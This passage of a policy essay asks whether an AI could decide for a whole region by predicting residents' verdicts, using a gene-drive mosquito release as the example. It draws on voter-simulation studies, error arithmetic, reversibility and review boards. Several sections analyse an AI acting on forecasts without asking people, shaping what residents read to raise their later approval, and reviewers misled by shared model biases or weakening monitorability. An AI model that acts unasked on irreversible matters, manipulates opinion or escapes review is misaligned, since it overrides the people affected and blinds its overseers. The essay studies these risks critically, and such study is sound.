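Here π is the probability that an investor says yes, and v is that investor's share of the fund. If everyone in a society had an equal vote, each v would be one divided by the number of people.

Fulay and colleagues note that a fund could also round each probability to a yes or no before adding, which can greatly change the result. If every resident had a 55% chance of approving the mosquito release, adding the probabilities would give 55% support, while rounding first would give 100%.

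The designers also have to decide what the model is predicting. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) distinguishes predicting which party a person will vote for from advising which party best fits their policy preferences. People often vote for a party whose policies they partly dislike, so the party that fits them best may not be the one they vote for. An AI that released mosquitoes because the release fit residents' stated values would be acting on its own advice rather than on a prediction of what residents would decide.

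### Tests against real votes

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) simulated American voters in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They used profiles of 10,912 survey respondents who had reported voting for one of the two main candidates. Each profile gave the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. They compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a much smaller model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

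For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly. Claude's forecast of the overall result was off by 3.1 percentage points and Llama's by 1.4. Llama, the smaller model, did slightly better that year, although Claude had been ahead for the two earlier elections. This suggests that a more capable model may be little more accurate if the profiles leave out what decides a person's vote.

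The errors for particular groups were much larger. Both models overestimated the Democratic vote among Native Americans by more than 13 points, although this group had only 89 respondents. Claude also underestimated the Democratic vote among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points in every election and overestimated it among women. As a result, its simulated gender gap was about three times the real one. These errors partly cancelled out in the national total.

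The models seem to have relied too heavily on stereotypes. Given only a voter's race, gender or education, Claude assigned every member of a given group to the same candidate in all 20 repetitions. There was no simple rule for which personal details to include. Leaving gender out of the full profile cut the largest gender error by 42%, with no significant loss of accuracy. But leaving out race made the racial errors worse, and Claude's estimate for Black voters went from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too low.

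A simulated electorate can sometimes match an ordinary opinion poll. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports a simulation of the 2021 Czech parliamentary election based on the profiles of real survey participants. With OpenAI's GPT-4o models, the average error was in the range of the errors in late estimates from Czech polling agencies. However, GPT-4o was released years after the election, so it may have learned the outcome from its training text.

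Referendums are closer to the mosquito decision, because voters accept or reject a specific proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave language models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendum proposals and asked them to vote. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 97.9% of them and xAI's Grok 4.20 on 60.4%. The figures imply that voters approved 22 of the 48 proposals, so a model that always answered no would have scored 54%. Grok answered no 94% of the time and scored only about six points higher than that. On close votes, where the winning side had 55% or less, the models' scores ranged from 38.5% to 92.3%.

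GPT-5.4's score is impressive, but Barmettler asked the models how they would vote themselves, not what the Swiss would decide. The models may also have memorized published results. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after the models' release dates, but this is weak evidence against memorization because the two models with reported figures, Llama and Cohere's Command A, had only eight such referendums each.

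Some models' answers depended on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of proposals, but Mistral's model did so on only half. If an AI like Mistral's decided for Switzerland, the language an engineer chose for the question could determine the outcome.

### Predicting policy choices and missing votes

Elections and referendums reduce opinion to a few options. Augmented democracy is the idea that each citizen could have a software agent to help express their views on many separate policies. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this idea with data from 267 volunteers in Brazil's 2022 election, who made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices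 of half the volunteers and used them to predict the other half's choices from their demographic details and political orientation.

The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2, correctly predicted people's choices between two policies 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tougher baseline assumed that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate than this baseline in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted choices between two policies from the same candidate, where party loyalty gives no guidance, with 65% to 77% accuracy.

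The models were most useful for estimating the group's overall preferences from a very small sample. Responses from a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the full group. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a quarter of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. These results come from 267 self-selected people, so they don't show how well the models would predict the preferences of Brazil's population.

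All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. Three also predicted younger people better than older people. These are older models, and others may have different biases. But Gudiño-Rosero warns that language models may represent remote communities poorly if those communities produce little of the models' training text. In the mosquito example, an AI might predict the views of students in the regional capital well but those of farmers near the release sites badly.

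Another proposal is to let AI vote for people who would otherwise abstain. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) summarises research on this based on a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland. Residents could divide 50,000 Swiss francs among 33 local projects, and 1,703 of the 14,310 people eligible took part. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. The city chose the winners by the method of equal shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget so that smaller groups can also get projects funded.

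The researchers examined what would happen if language models represented people who were likely to abstain. The models' biases and inconsistencies affected the outcome less under fair voting methods, such as equal shares, than under majority voting. Qi and colleagues add that the AI choices in this work agreed with human choices more consistently for the group as a whole than for individuals.

This is promising for city budgets, where a biased forecast might change only a few of the winning projects. But a mosquito release has only two possible outcomes, so it can't give each group part of what it wants. And when a person really abstains, there is no ballot to show whether the AI voted as she would have.

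### Why a million simulated citizens can be wrong

It is tempting to think that an AI could overcome these errors by simulating more people. Suppose that 48% of residents truly support the mosquito release, but the model leans four points towards approval. Each simulated resident then has a 52% chance of saying yes. The standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance, depends on the number of simulated residents, n:

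standard error = √(0.52 × 0.48 / n)

For a million simulated residents, this is about 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. The table shows how the forecast changes as the simulation grows, with an average result of 52% in each case.

| Simulated residents | Standard error | 95% of results fall between | Chance of showing a majority in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 42.2% and 61.8% | About 62% |
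| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 48.9% and 55.1% | About 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51.0% and 53.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 51.9% and 52.1% | Almost 100% |

Most residents are actually against, so the larger simulation is more certain to be wrong. A simulation of 100 people would at least leave the AI unsure. If officials instead polled 1,000 real residents at random and everyone answered honestly, the average result would be 48% in favour, and the poll would wrongly show a majority in favour only about 10% of the time. Real polls are also biased, because some people refuse to answer, but a poll of 1,000 people can still be better evidence than a simulation of a million.

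The total error combines the model's lean with the chance variation:

typical error = √(lean² + standard error²)

The typical error is about 4.3 points with 1,000 simulated residents and about 4.0 with a million, and adding more cannot bring it below four. Larger numbers reduce only the errors that differ from one simulated person to the next. If the model overestimates how willing people are to accept genetic technology, it will do so for every simulated person.

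Qi and colleagues asked Claude about each voter five times, and it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of them, so combining the answers barely reduced the group errors. When they tried to make Claude fairer by telling it not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, its error for Native American voters in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

Averaging several models' predictions would help if their errors cancelled out, but Barmettler's results suggest that they may not. On a questionnaire about Swiss policy, leading models from different companies gave more similar answers than politicians from the same party did. If the models share a bias, averaging won't remove it.

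Officials could instead measure the model's lean with random checks against real votes and subtract it from later forecasts, but this works only if the lean stays about the same. Llama's error in the overall result was 8.3 points for 2012, 4.7 for 2016 and 1.4 for 2020. Applying the 2012 correction to the 2020 forecast would have made it worse.

Whether a four-point overestimate matters depends on how much support the law requires. If the AI forecasts 70% approval and actual approval is 66%, a clear majority still supports the release. But if parliament had required support from more than two thirds of residents, the forecast would wrongly show that this requirement was met.

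### Which forecasts can anyone check?

To measure a model's accuracy, researchers need to compare its prediction with the actual answer. If the model is predicting current opinion, they can get that answer by asking people. A poll or vote on the mosquito release would show what residents think of it now, although the result may depend on the wording and on who takes part.

Forecasts of what people would think after debate are harder to check. Fulay and colleagues hope that AI representatives could eventually predict how investors would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. They compare this with assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen investors, who would learn about an issue and discuss it together. Researchers could test a model by having it predict an assembly's conclusions before the assembly met. But Fulay and colleagues consider it an open question whether language models can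 simulate the outcome of such a discussion.

Even a successful test would provide only partial ground truth, because the assembly's members would have debated the issue but the rest of the population would not. A second assembly might hear different experts, or include one unusually persuasive member, and reach another conclusion. There may be no single answer to what a million residents would think after debate, because their views would depend on the debate they had.

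Forecasting views on an option that nobody has encountered is harder still. Gudiño-Rosero distinguishes predicting the views of new people from predicting views on new proposals. The Brazilian test of overall preferences involved the first kind, since the 67 policies stayed the same. Researchers can imitate the second by hiding from the model a policy that people have already judged. But if the policy is new to the people as well, researchers have no judgments to compare with the forecast. Officials can explain the policy to residents and then ask their opinion, but only because the policy is now familiar to them.

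Success with familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Barmettler found that the models' answers to a general policy questionnaire did not predict their votes on concrete referendum proposals. Their answers agreed most with left-wing parties, while their votes agreed most with centrist ones. An AI could likewise have an excellent record on taxes and pensions and still misjudge how people would react to a gene drive.

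Waiting for people's reactions afterwards is not a reliable way to check a prediction. Earp and colleagues explain that doctors usually cannot verify a prediction about an unconscious patient, because there may be no record of what the patient wanted, and the patient cannot answer now and may never recover. Even a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness or the treatment, and so may give a different answer than they would have given before.

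A society can change in the same way. Ten years after a release, residents might approve of the new mosquitoes because fewer children die of malaria, or because they have grown used to them. Their approval would be good evidence about how the release turned out, but not about what they would have decided beforehand. If the AI acts without asking them, nobody can later find out how they would have voted, which is what the AI was supposed to predict.

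Unconscious patients cannot say whether a prediction of their wishes is right, so Earp and colleagues test predictors on people who can still answer, then use whichever method does best. The AI can test its predictions of today's opinion about the mosquitoes in the same way, but this requires asking a sample of residents, and officials who can do that can probably organise a vote.

### Who bears the mistakes?

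Suppose a hospital uses a predictor that is right 80% of the time and treats 1,000 unconscious patients on its advice. If the errors are independent, about 200 patients (usually between 175 and 225) will get treatment they would have refused or miss treatment they wanted. That is a lot of serious mistakes, but each affects only the patient whose wishes the predictor misjudged, and the other 800 or so get what they would have chosen.

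Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of correctly predicting whether a majority supports the mosquito release. There is then a one in five chance that it will make the wrong decision for all million residents. The AI may correctly predict that a particular resident would say no, but she will still get the new mosquitoes if it overestimates support among her neighbours.

In the example with 48% support, the release goes against the wishes of 520,000 people, but cancelling it would have gone against the wishes of 480,000. The error therefore leaves 40,000 more people without the outcome they want. By this count the mistake is smaller than it looks, because a small lean can reverse a majority only when opinion is closely divided.

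A much larger error can go unnoticed if it concerns a small group. Claude's estimate for Native American voters was off by 13.5 points, but they made up less than 2% of the 2020 sample, so the error moved the overall forecast by only about a quarter of a point. If the people living closest to the release sites were a similarly small group, the AI could badly misjudge their views and still predict the region's total almost perfectly.

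If many hospitals used the same software, it might make the same mistake about Christian Scientists in all of them. But because the patients would arrive one at a time, doctors could correct the software or stop using it after the first few families objected, before it harmed more patients. The mosquito release happens once, so a better model would come too late for everyone in the region.

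## Do narrow scope, reversibility and independent review still work for a whole society?

Some of an AI's forecasts will be wrong, and nobody can opt out of an indivisible decision. Residents have to rely on limits to what the AI may decide, the chance to undo mistakes, and outsiders who can stop the AI. These safeguards were developed for acts that affect one patient at a time.

### Could a list of permitted subjects hold?

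British donation law does not presume consent to novel transplants, but novel cases are roughly where an AI that predicts a society's verdict would be most useful. Officials can learn from years of surveys whether residents support bed nets, so they hardly need a forecast. They need one for an option nobody has voted on, where people's views are least settled and the AI has the fewest past answers to learn from. If a parliament limited the AI to familiar acts, as the law limits presumed consent to familiar transplants, the AI would be fairly safe but would give officials little new information.

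If the parliament limits the AI to a list of subjects, such as road repairs, clinic opening hours and mosquito control, it does not limit the size of the AI's effects. Mosquito control includes both clearing a blocked ditch and releasing a gene drive. Legislators could also list the permitted methods, but they cannot name a method nobody has invented. If they add "and similar measures", someone has to decide what counts as similar, and if the AI decides, it sets its own limits.

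A list of permitted effects would be firmer. The American rule on emergency research works roughly like this. It sets conditions on how much danger the patient is in, how poor the existing treatments are and whether the patient may benefit, rather than naming drugs or injuries. A parliament could let the AI act on a forecast only if the effects stay inside the region, fade within a year of the AI stopping, and cost no resident more than a fixed sum. New methods would face the same conditions as old ones. Scientists who do not depend on the AI would have to estimate the effects, because an AI that mispredicts what residents want may also mispredict how far the insects will fly.

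The gene drive would fail these conditions, so a narrow scope can protect a whole society only by keeping decisions like the mosquito release away from the AI.

People would probably push harder to loosen the conditions as the AI built up a record without complaints, much as Lewis drew on the lack of complaints to argue for widening the emergency research exception. But 1,000 uneventful decisions about clinic hours would be weak evidence about a gene drive, because residents know what it is like when a clinic closes at five and can get the hours changed back.

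### Small decisions that add up

Even a firm limit on each decision may not limit their combined effect. In his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, in New York State, lost its passenger railway. Travellers usually preferred to drive or fly, so the trains lost money and stopped running, and the town lost the one service it could rely on in bad weather. No traveller had chosen to end the service, and nobody had asked them whether they would pay to keep it.

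An AI could produce the same result even if all its forecasts were correct. Suppose the region has three districts with equal populations, and the AI may approve drainage schemes one at a time. Each scheme slightly benefits two districts and floods farmland in the third. The table shows the effect on each resident, in arbitrary units.

| District | Scheme A | Scheme B | Scheme C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
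| North | −5 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Centre | +1 | −5 | +1 | −3 |
| South | +1 | +1 | −5 | −3 |

If residents judge each scheme by its effect on themselves, two thirds approve of each one. The AI correctly predicts each approval and builds all three schemes. Every resident ends up worse off and would have rejected the three schemes as a package.

Three separate referendums would have produced the same result, so the problem is not unique to AI. But voters can learn from the first scheme before they decide on the second, whereas an AI could approve all three in an afternoon. Between votes, representatives from the flooded north could warn those from the centre that their district is next, and the two could agree to block the rest.

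One remedy is to cap the total effect of the AI's decisions as well as the effect of each one. A parliament could let the AI drain up to 5% of the region's wetland and then make it stop until members vote to renew its authority. This works for anything that officials can measure in hectares or money. It works less well when the decisions affect different things, because officials have no common unit for judging whether a new camera network, a new water charge and a change to the school day add up to something residents would refuse. A cap could also come too late for an irreversible act, which can do all its harm the first time.

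### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. An owner who leaves the land alone can still develop it once she knows more, but she cannot restore the wilderness after developing it. Preserving the land is therefore worth more than a calculation based only on today's estimates would suggest, even if the owner does not mind taking risks. Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

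The same reasoning applies to an AI that is unsure what a society wants. Suppose it predicts that people will welcome an act, and the prediction is right with a probability of 0.8. A welcome act gains 10 units and an unwelcome one loses 30. If the AI acts at once, the average result is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

This is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. But the AI could ask people first, at a cost of 1, and act only if they say yes:

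0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

Asking is worth 5 more than acting at once, because it avoids the one case in five that would lose 30. Now suppose that people can undo an unwelcome act, so that the total loss, including the cost of undoing it, is only 2. If the AI acts first and people reverse the act when they dislike it, the average result is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

So acting first is now better than asking. Asking burdens the AI every time, while undoing the act burdens people only when the prediction was wrong. On these figures, the AI is justified in acting before it asks because the act is reversible.

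A better forecast could also justify acting at once, but with an irreversible loss of 30, asking remains the better choice until the forecast is right about 96.7% of the time. At 80% accuracy, acting first is better whenever the total loss from an unwelcome act is below 5.

The calculation subtracts nothing for getting people's objections to the AI. If officials have to hold the same vote afterwards, and it again subtracts 1, acting first is worth only 6.6 and asking first is better. Acting first avoids the loss from voting if that loss comes mainly from delay, as it would during a deadly epidemic, but not if it comes mainly from the cost of printing and counting ballots.

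For the mosquito release, the harm from asking first comes mostly from delay, since people die of malaria while officials organise the vote. Those deaths are as irreversible as any change to the insects, so waiting is not fully reversible either, even though the release remains possible. Still, asking is better than acting at once as long as the loss from asking is less than 6, which is 60% of the whole gain from a welcome release. If the benefits came evenly over ten years, a year spent on debate and a vote would lose about a tenth of them.

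A supporter of the release could challenge the loss of 30 instead. Someone who thinks an unwelcome release would lose only 4 should prefer to act at once. The dispute would then be about how bad it is to impose a permanent change that most people reject, and the AI's accuracy would matter much less. The calculation also counts a release as welcome if a bare majority wants it, so it leaves out what the minority loses when the forecast is right.

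### How reversible is reversible enough?

Scientists might one day release a second genetic change that undoes the first, but the AI should allow for the chance that an untested remedy fails. Suppose an unwelcome release loses 2 if the remedy works and the full 30 if it does not. With the other figures unchanged, acting first is better than asking only if the remedy works more than about 89% of the time.

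A safer choice would be to start with insects that disappear on their own, like the ones Oxitec planned to release in Florida. An AI could show residents the result and ask them before moving on to a gene drive. This would cost more, because someone has to keep breeding and releasing the insects, and it might save fewer lives. But residents could end the releases by telling the AI to stop.

Even an act that people can undo becomes harder to undo with time. After several years with the new mosquitoes, the region may have closed its spraying programme and moved its trained staff to other jobs. If the total loss from an unwelcome act starts at 2 and rises by 1 each year, it reaches 5 after three years, and acting first is then no better than asking would have been. A law that relies on reversibility therefore needs a date by which someone must ask people what they think, and a rule for what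 happens if nobody does. The act's supporters have a reason to hold the vote on time if the act lapses without one, but a reason to delay it if the act continues by default.

Undoing the act also has to be decided for everyone at once. By the time of the vote, some residents will have planned their lives around the new situation, and nobody can keep it for them while ending it for their neighbours.

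### When people get used to a change

Reversibility also depends on people still objecting by the time anyone asks them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has shifted unintentionally to fit what is available. He argues that such preferences are a poor basis for judging what is good for people, so the fox's lack of interest in the grapes does not justify keeping them out of his reach.

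A society can adapt as well. Suppose 48% of residents would have approved of the mosquito release beforehand, and the AI goes ahead anyway. Over ten years, a quarter of the 52% who were against it get used to the new insects. Approval is now 61%, so the release would win a vote, even if nobody has learned anything new about malaria or mosquitoes.

But people also change their minds for good reasons. Some former opponents may approve because they expected the release to harm wildlife and it did not. Elster suggests restoring the old conditions to tell learning from adaptation. A man who moves from the city to the countryside may come to prefer the countryside. If he moves back to the city and still prefers the countryside, he probably learned something there, but if he soon prefers the city again, he had only grown used to wherever he was living.

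In 2006 Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city for seven months, stopped the charge and then held a referendum. A narrow majority in the city, having lived both with and without the charge, voted to bring it back. Their vote is much better evidence of acceptance than a poll taken while the charge was still running. Nobody could run the same test on a gene drive, because the old mosquitoes would be gone. It is therefore harder to find out whether people have accepted an irreversible act or only grown used to it.

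Adaptation also gives an AI bad incentives if it aims for people's later approval. Suppose the AI compares two ways to control malaria. Residents would choose the first today, but they would adapt more fully to the second and approve of it more strongly in ten years. An AI that maximises later approval would pick the second. It could also raise later approval by influencing what people read about the release, and its forecast would then come true partly because of that influence.

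*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting and drifting. People opt when they face a life-changing step as a choice of their own, convert when they come under pressure to adopt new values, and drift when they enter a new life through inertia or circumstance. Someone may be happy with a life she drifted into or unhappy with one she chose, so her satisfaction afterwards does not show how she entered it. The paper is mainly about AI advice on careers and other personal choices, but it also covers groups. Under this distinction, residents who wake up to new mosquitoes have not opted for them, even if they later become content with them.

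Ji also doubts that prediction can settle such choices beforehand. Some experiences change what people know and care about, so people cannot fully judge the resulting future in advance. Ji warns that a probability can make this kind of future look more settled than it is. Voters would also be guessing, but they would be choosing to take the risk.

Later approval still has some value. Everyone grows up with roads, borders and laws that earlier generations chose, and it would be strange to disregard people's attachment to them. If people approve of the new mosquitoes after ten years, that is a good reason to keep them, but a poor reason to think the AI was entitled to release them without asking. An AI that foresees this approval cannot treat it as permission.

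### What makes a reviewer independent?

A reviewer protects people only by noticing errors that the decider has missed. Suppose the AI is wrong about one decision in five, and a review board catches 90% of errors. If the board's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the chance that a decision is wrong and still gets through is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

Now suppose the board relies on a language model that has learned from much the same text as the AI. The models may then share a bias, as models from different companies seemed to do in Barmettler's tests. If the board's model makes half of the AI's errors too, the board misses all of those and a tenth of the rest:

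0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.11

So 11% of decisions are wrong and still get through, over five times as many as before. A second board that uses the same kind of model barely helps. Even if it catches 90% of the errors the first board could have caught but missed, the figure falls only to 10.1%, because both boards share most of these errors.

A board can also lose its independence by relying on the AI's account. Suppose the AI tells the board that 70% of residents would approve, and attaches a summary of its evidence. The AI chose the wording of the question, the people it simulated and the risks it described to them. Board members could read the whole summary, find no mistake and still approve a release that residents would reject. To find out whether residents would approve, the board would need to write its own question and choose which residents to ask.

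Independent review also depends on money, time and power. Board members who lose their income if they reject a proposal have a reason to approve it. A board that gets an hour to examine a year's work can do little more than approve it. A board that can only publish criticism cannot protect residents from an irreversible act, since the criticism may appear after the insects have gone. As written, the American rule on emergency research meets most of these conditions.

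A reviewer of a single irreversible act also has no chance to learn from mistakes. An ethics board that approves a bad trial can be stricter with the next one, but some proposed safeguards for AI would be used only once. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an AI guided by humanity's extrapolated wishes includes a "Last Judge", a person who could veto the outcome and would have to decide correctly the first time.

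### Outside review of AI in late 2026

No existing institution reviews an AI's forecasts of what a society would decide. The closest equivalent is outside review of the most advanced AI models, a practice that companies and governments began to expand in 2026. These reviewers look for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, but they face the same questions about access, money and power that reviewers of forecasts would face.

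In January 2026, *Claude's new constitution* introduced the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, even over its other ethical aims. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That reason also applies to predicted verdicts, since such a model might confidently misjudge what people want. But the constitution creates no outside reviewer, since Anthropic writes it, trains Claude on it and can change it.

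In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work with access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally.

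Embedded evaluators can see things that outsiders miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside testers have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but its reasoning also applies to the board that sees only the AI's finished forecast.

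However, the arrangement gives evaluators little power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team uses equipment and office space supplied by Anthropic, and that the company can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up such evaluation.

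*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered no a month before METR's team started. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Some METR staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR itself had disclosed, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator but weaker objections to letting it in, since a published report from people with inside access can still reveal problems that Anthropic missed or would have kept quiet.

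The American government has so far left most of this to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement between President Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

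Amodei has since called for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles that include required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he wants government agencies or testers they license to examine the most advanced models. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company planned to use it only internally. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

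This would let reviewers stop something, which METR cannot do. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. An AI that misjudged what residents think of mosquitoes might pass all of them. Congress also may not pass such a law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and plan to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

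Amodei's plan also includes a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before using it for that kind of research. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning implies that such a delay is useful only if people learn something from it, so its usefulness depends on what evaluators can find out in 14 days.

Reviewers may also find the models harder to understand. On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its findings on monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) explains that developers typically use one advanced AI to watch another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of models that let such monitors catch bad behaviour, and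 found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Those tests concerned agents that misbehave, which is a different problem from honest mistakes about public opinion. But a board that asks an AI why it expects 70% approval would also be reading the AI's stated reasoning, which may not show how the AI reached the number. If the board uses another model to read that reasoning, it may repeat that model's errors.

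### Random checks against real votes

Reviewers can test an AI's forecasts without understanding the AI by comparing them with what people actually decide, and they need to check only some of them. In *Predictocracy* (2008), the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed that governments could base many decisions on prediction markets, in which people bet on what an official decision-maker would conclude. The government would follow the market's forecast in most cases. It would send a small, random share of cases to the decision-maker and use those decisions to settle the bets. Since nobody knows in advance which cases will be picked, traders have a reason to forecast all of them carefully.

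In the mid-2010s, the computer scientist Paul Christiano developed a similar idea for AI, in which a machine predicts what a person would decide after careful thought and acts on the prediction. Occasionally the person decides instead, which settles that case and improves later predictions.

For the region, a parliament could require the AI to file each forecast under seal. Officials would then draw lots in public to choose some of the proposals, hold a vote on those and follow the result. The AI must not know which proposals will go to a vote when it makes its forecasts, or it could take more care over those. Residents should not see the forecast before they vote, because some might follow it and others might stay at home if the result looked certain. Unlike a simulated electorate, these voters would not share the AI's biases, and their decisions would have the authority that a forecast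 lacks.

A modest number of checks can expose an unreliable AI. Suppose that 5% of its forecasts are wrong and officials check 60 of them. The probability that all 60 turn out to be right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

So the checks would miss every error only about 5% of the time. Sixty region-wide votes in a year would be more than one a week, but officials could put most proposals to random samples of residents instead, though the samples would sometimes give the wrong answer when opinion is closely divided. To catch an AI that is wrong only 1% of the time just as reliably, officials would need about 300 checks.

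These checks measure how often the AI is wrong, but they protect people only in the cases that officials select. If the AI makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong, 60 random checks will find three of the errors on average and leave 47. That may be tolerable for clinic hours, since residents will complain and the AI can restore the old hours. But if one of the 1,000 decisions is the mosquito release, there is a 94% chance that officials will not check it. If it is also one of the 50 errors, the AI's 950 correct decisions will not protect anyone from its effects.

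Sixty checks on roads, clinics and school meals would not show how well the AI predicts opinion on a gene drive. Officials can deal with this by checking important or unfamiliar decisions more often than routine ones. A sensible rule would make a check more likely when an error could do more harm or would be harder to undo. For a permanent change that affects everyone in the region, such as releasing a gene drive, the chance of a check would have to be close to 100%, so residents would almost certainly vote on the release themselves.

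## What could protect dissenters when nobody can leave?

If residents vote on the mosquito release and 70% say yes, the decision has an authority that a forecast lacks, but 300,000 people still have to live with insects they voted against. A right to opt out would have spared them, shown officials how many people object, and put pressure on whoever was deciding. Judges, economists and computer scientists have developed procedures for groups whose members cannot leave, and each does some of what a right to opt out would do. But most of these procedures rely on people speaking for themselves, and an AI that acts on forecasts would instead predict what they would say.

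### Lawsuits that bind people who never joined them

American courts often have to decide whether members of a group may leave it. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group, the class, and the judgment generally binds every member. Most members never appear in court, and some do not know the case exists. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out which cases can proceed this way and treats claims for money differently from requests for a court order.

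Class actions for money usually fall under Rule 23(b)(3), the most common category according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024). Suppose a bank overcharged a million customers by $50 each. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $50, but together the claims are worth $50 million. The customers must receive notice of the case, and any of them can opt out and keep the right to sue alone. Opting out is easy to allow because the bank can pay some customers and not others.

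Rule 23(b)(2) covers orders that require a defendant to change how it treats the whole class, as in many civil rights cases. If a court orders a city to scrap a discriminatory hiring test, the city can no longer use it for any applicant, even one who expected to do well on it. She has no right to opt out, and the rule does not require anyone to notify her.

People also can't opt out of a few class actions over money. If a fund holds $10 million and injured people have claims on it worth $50 million, anyone who left the class to sue alone could empty the fund before the others got anything, so Rule 23(b)(1) allows a court to keep everyone in.

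The leading case on opting out is the Supreme Court's *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985). Phillips, a gas producer, had held back royalties from people with rights in its gas leases and later paid them without interest. Three of them sued in Kansas on behalf of 33,000 owners, whose claims averaged about $100. Each owner was sent a letter with a form for leaving the case. About 3,400 returned the form, and another 1,500 were left out of the class because their letters never arrived.

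The Supreme Court held that a state can bind an absent owner to a judgment about money if she receives notice, has a chance to take part, can opt out, and has representatives who adequately protect her interests. It rejected Phillips's argument that silence was not consent and that Kansas could bind owners from other states only if they had opted in. Many people with small claims would never return a form asking to join, so an opt-in rule would leave them with nothing. The court also stressed that a class action places few burdens on absent members, who need no lawyer and almost never have to pay costs.

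This presumption is more careful than the one in Britain's organ donation laws. The class excluded people who had not received the letter, whereas the British laws presume consent even from long-standing residents who have never heard of them. The stakes were also much lower, since a royalty owner who stayed silent by mistake could lose a claim worth about $100 but had nothing done to her body or surroundings.

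The ruling covered only cases wholly or mainly about money, and the court expressly gave no view on other kinds of order. This gave lawyers a reason to put money claims into a case that nobody could leave. According to an opinion in a later case, *Ticor v. Brown*, courts would go on certifying classes that members could not leave, even when those members also had claims for damages.

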